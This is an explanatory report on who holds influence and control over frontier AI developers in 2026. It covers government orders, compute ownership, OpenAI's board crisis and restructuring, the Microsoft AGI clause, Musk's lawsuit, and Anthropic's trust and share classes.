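# Political and commercial influence over frontier AI developers, and the contest for control of AGI

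## What there is to control, and who wants it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In December 2026 three American companies lead the field: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, the part of Google that makes Gemini. All three say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Armies, banks and hospitals already use these companies' products, and many outsiders want a say in what the companies build, who may use it and who gets the money. Since 2023 these outsiders have sought influence through shareholdings, contracts, lawsuits, government orders and theft.

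Many of the interested parties had lunch together on 17 June 2026, at the annual summit of the Group of Seven (G7, a club of large industrial democracies) in Évian-les-Bains in the French Alps. Axios' *New global order* (2026) described President Trump sitting between Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sat beside the French president, Emmanuel Macron. According to Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), this was only the second time in the G7's 52 years that its leaders had met private companies in a formal summit session. The first was with internet executives in 2011.

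Five days before the lunch, the US government showed its power over one of the guests by ordering Anthropic to bar all non-Americans, inside or outside the country, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's most advanced models. The government cited a national security concern but did not specify it. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reported that Anthropic complied by withdrawing both models from every customer. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said on the way to the summit that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify".

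So the other governments came to Évian wanting access to American models but also wanting not to depend on them. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, found both aims in the outcome. The leaders agreed to share data and work towards common ways of testing models, while several of them were already paying for domestic alternatives. The executives had their own interests, as two of their three companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit*. Altman nonetheless told the leaders privately, "No single lab should be making the decisions." The United Arab Emirates, a Gulf oil state, was also a guest, but China was not at the summit. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto thought the invitations to the Emirates and the executives were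 the two most revealing of the summit.

Heads of government have to bargain like this because their governments did not pay for the technology and do not have it. Public money drove nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. For AI, Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* compares about $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defense AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. The companies also have most of the knowledge of how to build the models and where they are weak.

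### What a developer has

A frontier developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. The weights would fit on a handful of disks, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, even without the developer's consent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret and let customers reach the models only over the internet. Other developers publish theirs as open-weight models, which *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines as models that anyone can download and run.

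Enough computers are harder to get. Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity needed to train and run models. OpenAI's compute drew about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. That comparison comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which also estimates how much compute the five largest American developers use, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip. A companion study, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), covers who owns the chips.

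| Developer | Models | Compute used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Main source of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT | 1.74 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini | 1.58 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | Claude | 1.19 million | Rented from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Llama, Muse | 1.00 million | Its parent, Meta |
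| SpaceXAI (also called xAI) | Grok | 0.62 million | Its own group's data centers |

These are middle estimates with wide margins; DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The pattern of ownership is more certain. By Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad.

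The race among the leading American developers is close. In an independent comparison by Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the newest Gemini model ranked third on 18 November 2026, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. China, by contrast, has dozens of companies with competitive models, according to Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and the food-delivery company Meituan also maintain model families.

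"At or near the highest capability" is too loose a test for a statute. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) instead covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The computing threshold is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a state agency must review the definitions every year.

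AGI has no agreed threshold, though for years a good deal of money depended on where it was set. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early corporate backer, had accepted a contract under which it would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so somebody had to decide what would count. Willison (2026) traces the attempts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under a 2023 agreement, which the press described a year later, AGI meant systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts was to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. In April 2026 the companies agreed on payments that no longer depend on technical progress, which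 Willison takes to be the end of the clause.

### The levers

A lever of control is any means of changing what a developer does. Seven recur in the disputes since 2023.

Under company law, shareholders usually elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. Anyone who can name a majority of the board can therefore replace the management.

Investors have influence over frontier AI developers because the developers need their money. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Companies with bills that large return to investors repeatedly, and each time an investor can attach conditions or decline to invest.

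Companies that rent out compute have power over OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use. A cloud company can raise its prices, serve another customer first or decline to renew a contract. Some of these companies also compete with the developers they supply. Google rents chips to Anthropic, and so does SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI.

A contract can constrain a developer without giving the other party a vote in its decisions. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced in April, Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI's products normally appear first on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap.

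A government can issue legal orders to a developer without owning shares in it or having a contract with it, as Anthropic found in June. Governments also have milder measures. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists antitrust suits, fines, compulsory audits, export controls and restrictions on access to the electricity grid.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without going through the company. A state, criminal group or insider that stole the weights could remove the model's safeguards, and the developer could not recall the copy. California requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders.

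Staff loyalty matters because much of the know-how is in employees' heads, and employees can resign. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days.

Companies can also put pressure on governments. Singh and Reuel give examples of firms that threaten to relocate, lobby for rules that suit them or keep the workings of their models secret from regulators. They also object to treating the whole relationship as a fight, because states subsidize developers and developers strengthen states, often in the same year. That objection is fair, and it makes almost any deal harder to interpret, because a government contract may be pressure on a company, a favor to it, or both.

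### Influence and control

Influence is a say in a decision, while control is the power to make it. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability of carrying out one's will despite resistance. Resistance matters here because an investor whose advice management always takes may seem to control the company until the two disagree.

Voting control is the power to decide shareholder votes or choose directors. Economic interest is the right to a share of the company's value. A company's legal structure can give a shareholder much more of one than the other. Quillon AI, a hypothetical developer, is worth $100 billion and has 100 million shares. The founders' shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one. The largest outside shareholder is a cloud company that also rents chips to Quillon. This makes it a strategic investor, meaning one that owns part of a developer and also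 sells to it, buys from it or competes with it.

| Holder | Shares | Economic interest | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10 million | 10% ($10 billion) | 100 million | 52.6% |
| Cloud company | 30 million | 30% ($30 billion) | 30 million | 15.8% |
| Other investors | 60 million | 60% ($60 billion) | 60 million | 31.6% |

The cloud company has three times as much money at stake as the founders, but the founders can always outvote it. It still has a lot of influence because it can suggest privately that next year's chips may go to someone else.

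Now suppose Quillon's charter lets a trust with no economic interest in the company choose three of the five directors. The trust then controls the board, but the founders, with their 52.6%, still decide whatever the charter leaves to shareholders, such as a sale of the company. If a government orders Quillon to stop serving foreigners, the power over that decision belongs to the government, which isn't in the table. Who controls Quillon therefore depends on the particular decision and on what would happen if the other parties resisted.

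### Why AGI might be different, and why it might not

If AGI arrives, control of it would be worth more than the profits from selling it. AGI would supply skilled labor for almost any purpose, including AI research, and whoever directed it would need fewer people to agree to their plans. Segal thinks a company that went further and built superintelligence, a hypothetical AI better than humans in every field, could launch cyberattacks, sway politics or devise new weapons. If such systems also sped up their own development, competitors might never catch up.

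The columnist Gautam Mukunda, in The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*, adds that everyone can get richer but power is zero-sum, so giving a chief executive a seat at the G7 table leaves elected leaders with less influence. His precedent is the British East India Company, which taxed, judged and ruled much of India with an army of some 260,000, about twice the size of Britain's own. Britain eventually nationalized the company, which suggests that a state can take back such power, but the company had by then ruled for about a century.

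Besides the possibility that AGI may not come soon, there are two other doubts about all this. One is whether any developer can stay ahead for long. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when the weights came out in early November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), using other measures, puts the usual lag at about four months. A company can charge more while it has a lead of that size, but it is hard to see how it could use the lead to rule anything.

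But these figures cover only models that the public can use, and as Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Publishing a model also doesn't put its users level with the leader, because someone with the weights and a thousand chips cannot do what someone with a million chips can. A three-month gap could also matter much more than it does now if AI takes over most of the work of improving AI.

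The other doubt is whether a lead would convert into power at all. OpenAI and Anthropic run on rented machines in buildings that governments can reach, and in June a single order took one of the two companies' strongest models off the market. On present evidence, a state can still stop a developer more easily than a developer can defy a state. This is more reassuring to people who fear a company taking over than to those who fear a government doing so with a company's models. How a small group might take over depends on who controls what when the systems become capable enough.

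### Four questions

Disputes over these companies vary widely, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each: who applied the pressure, which lever they used, what changed hands, and what stopped or limited them.

The third question needs the most care because announcements tend to overstate or understate what changed hands. It may be money, shares, board seats, data, a copy of the weights or a promise about future conduct. Sometimes a threat is enough and nothing changes hands. The answer to the last question may be a court, a rival bidder, a clause in a charter, a staff revolt, or a decision that continuing is not worth it.

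The questions can be answered fairly briefly for the June order against Anthropic. The US government applied the pressure, by legal order. No shares or weights changed hands, but customers everywhere lost access to two models, and the government established that it could decide who had access. Anthropic complied, so the government's immediate problem was with its allies, who arrived at Évian three days later talking about suppliers that the United States could not cut off.

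## OpenAI: founders, a nonprofit board and Microsoft

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several other researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Their main worry was Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. In May 2015, Altman had written to Musk that AI was probably unstoppable, so it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) describes the founders' shared fear that one person or for-profit company would control advanced AI.

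A nonprofit suited that fear because it has no shareholders, so nobody can buy a majority of it, and its directors owe their duties to a charitable purpose. But OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, so no outsider could vote them out. A nonprofit also can't raise money by selling shares. The founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but by OpenAI's later count it received about $130 million in donations, including $38 million from Musk.

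### Musk's attempt to take control

In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat a top professional at the video game Dota 2, and the founders concluded that much larger computers would let them go much further. "To make progress in AI, you need a big computer," Sutskever told a jury nine years later. The Ringer (2026) reported his testimony that the talks about a for-profit company began with the question of how to pay for such a computer.

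All the founders in the talks accepted that they needed a for-profit arm, but they couldn't agree on who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive, to hold a majority of the shares and to control the board at first. He wrote that his control would "change quickly" as the board grew to about twelve people. In an email of 20 September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that he claimed not to want control of the final AGI, yet had shown them that "absolute control is extremely important to you". They argued that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, so it should not adopt a structure in which he could become the dictator. In the same email they asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive.

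Musk had leverage as OpenAI's largest donor, and he replied that he would stop funding it until the others committed to staying. Early in 2018 he suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, and they refused that too. He left the board in February 2018, citing a conflict with Tesla's own AI work, according to Legum's *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (2026). Sutskever remembered Musk putting OpenAI's chance of success at zero.

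Musk still had a connection to OpenAI through Shivon Zilis, who advised the company and worked for him. She asked him that year whether she should stay "close and friendly to OpenAI to keep info flowing". She later sat on OpenAI's board, from 2020 to 2023.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI still needed the money, so in March 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit, which also governed the subsidiary. OpenAI advised investors in its documents to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

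Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and $13 billion in all by 2023. OpenAI spent much of this on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft got a license to OpenAI's technology and a share of its revenue but no seat on the board, so it had no formal say in who ran the company.

### November 2023

By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members, because three directors had left that year and the rest had not agreed on replacements. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. A majority could dismiss the chief executive or remove a director without anyone else's consent. Altman had one vote and no shares of his own in the company.

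Sutskever had collected complaints about Altman's honesty in a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, much of it drawn from material supplied by Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the outside directors dismissed Altman over a video call. Their public statement said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that evening. Murati became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the dismissal shortly before the public did.

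On Saturday the investors pressed for Altman's return, with support from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that Altman's removal was due to a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance or anything related to the company's finances or safety practices. This left employees wondering why the board had acted. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, with Dario Amodei as a possible chief executive, but the discussions did not lead to a deal.

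On Sunday Altman went to the office to negotiate. Murati now wanted him back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming site Twitch. Shortly before midnight Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday employees circulated a letter threatening to follow both men unless the board reinstated them and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

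Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides announced a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. The new members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

### Why the board lost

WilmerHale, a law firm that the new directors hired, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its broad discretion in firing Altman, but that his conduct had not required his removal. The old directors lost the dispute because they could fire him but controlled very little of what made the company valuable.

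Employees could take their know-how with them, and Microsoft owned the computers and had a license to the models. Once Nadella offered to hire everyone, Microsoft could reunite the staff, machines and technology outside the nonprofit's control. Nadella said as much that week: "We are below them, above them, around them." If the directors held firm, they risked keeping a charity with a famous name but almost no staff. Toner reportedly told executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, which is a defensible reading of the charter. But the charter did not bind Microsoft, so the same work would probably have continued at an ordinary corporation.

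The staff had a financial motive as well as loyalty to Altman. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis endangered the sale. The directors made things worse by refusing to give examples of what Altman had done. Toner has since said that Altman withheld information for years and that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she had said this on the Friday he was fired, some of the 700 employees might have hesitated to support him.

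It's hard to know how many employees would have gone to Microsoft. Moving a whole company would have been slow, and Nadella had good reason to prefer OpenAI intact, but the threat only had to be credible for a few days. The old directors gave way but won some concessions, since Altman stayed off the board until March 2024 and had to accept the investigation. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

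### The plan to remove the nonprofit, and Musk's offer

Investors wanted OpenAI to become a more conventional company. Up to half of a $40 billion financing led by SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, depended on a restructuring that would lift the caps on returns. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would have received shares but lost control of the subsidiary.

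On 10 February 2025 Musk, who by then had his own AI company, xAI, led a group of investors in offering $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board unanimously refused within the week and said OpenAI was not for sale. The offer was still awkward for OpenAI, because a charity that gives up an asset has to get a fair price for it, and there was now a public bid to compare with. OpenAI called the bid a sham and made it part of a countersuit that accused Musk of a "years-long harassment campaign". A judge allowed the countersuit to go forward, as PYMNTS reported in *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*.

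The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more power over the plan than Musk did, because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit with its assets in California and both officials supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial advisers. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objected to the original plan, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. Both let the revised plan proceed that October.

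### How 26% of the stock chooses the whole board

The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the holdings as of the restructuring's close in October 2025, when the business was valued at about $500 billion.

| Holder | Share of the stock | Approximate value | Power to appoint directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | Appoints all of them |
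| Microsoft | About 27% | $135 billion | None |
| Current and former employees, other investors | 47% | $235 billion | None |

The foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

The foundation's power to appoint the company's board comes from its Class N shares, which only it holds, and doesn't depend on its 26% stake. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors for as long as the foundation keeps those shares. The memorandum also lets the foundation remove directors, but doesn't call this power "sole", which leaves room for other shareholders to have a similar right. If they did remove a director, the foundation would still choose the replacement.

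The company needs the foundation's written approval to sell itself, change its stated mission or issue more Class N shares. These rights protect the foundation's control even if its stake is diluted, which has probably begun. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that defense lawyers at the 2026 trial valued the stake at roughly $200 billion. That is about 23% of the $852 billion at which investors then valued OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the company filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. Buyers would get a share of the profits but no power to appoint directors, and the same would presumably apply to the shares OpenAI has offered the US government.

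### What the attorneys general obtained

The two states' conditions are largely the same. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can halt a model's release even if the model passes the company's own risk tests. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a director of the company. The foundation can also use the company's research, models and staff for its charitable work.

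California's agreement with OpenAI also requires the foundation to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or any weakening of the Class N shares. The foundation must pay for the experts who review such a change. Senior people from the company must be available to the attorney general's office every quarter, and a court in San Francisco would settle disputes over the agreement. The headquarters stay in California, subject to the directors' legal duties.

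Notice is weaker than a veto, though an official with three weeks' warning can go to court. The more serious weakness is that most of the same people sit on both boards. The foundation had eight directors at the closing, including Altman, and all except Kolter were also directors of the company. One more has to leave the company's board within a year, which leaves six who are supposed to supervise themselves. Experts quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* thought the business could end up in control in several ways. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

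That goes a little too far, because the nonprofit's board did try once, in November 2023. Still, the attempt supports Weissman's conclusion, and nothing in the conditions would stop the staff from threatening to leave again, though no memorandum could have guaranteed their loyalty. Jennings and Bonta could answer that they started with a plan to end the nonprofit's control and finished with enforceable promises to keep it.

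### The Microsoft contract and the AGI clause

Microsoft also set terms for consenting to the restructuring, and much of the bargaining was over AGI. In the original 2019 arrangement, as Willison quotes it, OpenAI would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI got capital and computers, while Microsoft got products to sell, growing demand for Azure and, later, the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its cloud. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at 20% of revenue.

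The nonprofit could have taken the technology back from Microsoft when it mattered most by declaring AGI, and TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that the decision had rested with OpenAI's board alone. This gave OpenAI leverage over its largest investor without having to build AGI, since Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration, according to Fortune (2025). The 2023 definition of AGI by profits gave Microsoft some protection, but it also tied a safeguard for humanity to financial returns.

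The companies rewrote the contract on the day the restructuring closed, and again on 27 April 2026.

| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | No role in the published terms |
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Only technology short of AGI | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
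| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | 20% | Until the panel verifies AGI | Same percentage through 2030, up to a cap |
| Clouds that may offer OpenAI's models to developers | Microsoft's | Microsoft's until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Any |

The October terms (OpenAI, 2025) separated the finished models from the confidential methods for making them. Microsoft's rights to the methods would last until 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. The terms did not count model weights among the methods, so Microsoft kept its rights to the weights through 2032, even after AGI. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In return, Microsoft supported the restructuring and gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI without OpenAI.

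The next revision followed a dispute over Amazon. Early in 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which would use Amazon's chips and cloud. Microsoft hinted at a challenge but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Under the April settlement, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. It also no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). The AGI clause disappeared two months after the companies had insisted, in February, that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged.

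Both companies can plan more easily without the clause, but it was the only term in the contract that allowed the nonprofit to withhold AGI from Microsoft, its main commercial partner. Microsoft will have a license to whatever OpenAI builds before 2032.

### The trial

Musk first sued in February 2024, withdrew the case, and sued again in federal court on 5 August 2024. He said his donations had created a charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI held the money for a specific public purpose, and that Altman and Brockman had breached it and unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company unwound. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI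 Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026).

The trial opened in Oakland in late April. Berg (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* that the parties had agreed that the jury's verdict would only advise Judge Gonzalez Rogers and that she would deal with remedies separately. The verdict form put the statute of limitations first. On 18 May, after less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, without deciding the merits of his claims. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims.

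According to The American Bazaar, Musk's breach of trust claim failed if his grievance dated from before 5 August 2021, three years before he sued. The cut-off was 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment and 14 November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft, which he added later. Musk testified that he had understood what was happening only in stages, the last of them around 2022. His own post from September 2020, which said OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", counted against him.

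Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He was right that the court had not decided whether there was a trust or whether anyone had broken it, but the phrase undersells the time limit, which exists because memories fade and documents disappear. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported the judge's view that the timing was a question of fact and that substantial evidence supported the answer. Appeals courts seldom overturn such findings. An advisory verdict technically has "no standing" on appeal, according to a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), so the higher court would be reviewing the judge's own finding.

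Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft survived because Gonzalez Rogers had put them on hold in 2025. On 1 July 2026 she appointed a mediator for them (MLex, *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI*, 2026). Days later she issued an order that could lead to a hearing (Swift and Wilts, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, 2026). She seems unlikely to be easily persuaded, since she said after the trial that there was "a lot of competition" in the industry.

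### Was a charity taken, or did Musk want it for himself?

Musk told the jury, "It's not OK to steal a charity," according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). His lawyers argued that after 2019 OpenAI moved its staff and intellectual property into the for-profit company and left the nonprofit as a shell. Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion.

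OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's gifts had no conditions attached, that OpenAI had spent them years earlier, and that he had supported a for-profit company himself. They also pointed out that the nonprofit is now among the richest in the world. This is a strong answer if its wealth is compared with the $130 million it once received in donations, but it is fairer to compare it with what the nonprofit was entitled to just before the restructuring, which was everything above the caps.

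Suppose the caps for all investors and employees had added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received little or nothing under the old terms, but would receive $130 billion from 26% of the stock under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old terms, compared with $2.6 trillion plus the warrant under the new ones. The exchange was therefore good for the foundation if OpenAI becomes a very large company without building the AGI in its charter, but bad if it does build AGI, which is the outcome the caps were designed for. "Stolen" is too strong a word for a deal that two attorneys general reviewed and the nonprofit's board approved, though most of the directors who approved it sat on both sides of the deal.

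The evidence that Musk wanted control of OpenAI is stronger than the evidence of theft. He asked for control in writing in 2017, tried to attach OpenAI to Tesla, started a for-profit competitor and then bid for the nonprofit's assets. His best defense is that he promised his control would be temporary and that someone was going to end up in charge anyway. But his motives don't settle what happened to the charity, and he could still be right that others took it for themselves.

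Altman testified that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", and used this against Musk. The same principle applies to Altman. He doesn't hold a majority of votes, and the foundation's directors can have him dismissed. The last board that tried to dismiss him had the same right, but within five days he had returned and three of the four directors who had voted against him had left the board.

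## Anthropic: a trust, seven founders and the cloud companies

Seven people who had worked at OpenAI founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. They made it a public benefit corporation with no parent charity. In 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and choose some of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes it as a purpose trust, meaning the trustees manage it for a stated purpose and not for named beneficiaries. At first the trust could choose one of the five directors, and its share was to grow with time and fundraising until it could choose a majority.

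Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates that majority to April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The majority lasted about a month, because another of the trust's four directors resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter, reports that the seat was still empty in early October. The vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, two of whom were the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The charter let the chief executive break most ties.

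### Five classes of stock

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The statement describes five classes of stock, which almost completely separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
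| N | Mainly strategic investors, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

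The founders' single Class F share always has 50.1% of the total votes. If all the other shares carry 1,000 votes, it carries 1,000 × 50.1 ÷ 49.9, or about 1,004, and if Anthropic later issued enough stock to bring the other votes to 2,000, it would carry about 2,008. Unlike the founders of the hypothetical Quillon AI, Anthropic's founders therefore can't lose their majority because the company sells new shares.

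The founders need the special share because they own so little of the company. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each holding is less than 2% of the stock but was worth about $20 billion at the listing price. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted that Amodei's stake was among the smallest of any founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades.

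A majority of the seven founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share, so no single founder controls it. If they can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Companies once used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers.

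An investor with 15% of Anthropic's value, all of it in Class N shares, has no votes. It is still entitled to 15% of whatever the shareholders receive, a claim worth about $165 billion at the listing price. If there were 1,000 Class A and Class N shares in total and the investor had 150 of them, the other 850 would carry 850 votes and the Class F share about 853. If the investor sold all its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they would generally convert to Class A. The buyer would then have 150 of 2,004 votes, or 7.5%, and the founders would still have 50.1%.

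So the investor can't gain votes by waiting, and it can pass votes on only by giving up its stake. Its only voting protection comes from Delaware law, which lets a class of shareholders vote on charter amendments that would worsen that class's rights.

### Who can remove the trust

The trust chooses four of the seven directors, enough to dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders cannot remove those four in the general vote, so the founders' 50.1% of that vote doesn't give them control of the board. Either the trust's directors or the founders could block a sale of the company, which under Delaware law normally needs the approval of both the directors and the shareholders. The founders' position would be much stronger if they could abolish the trust or change its powers.

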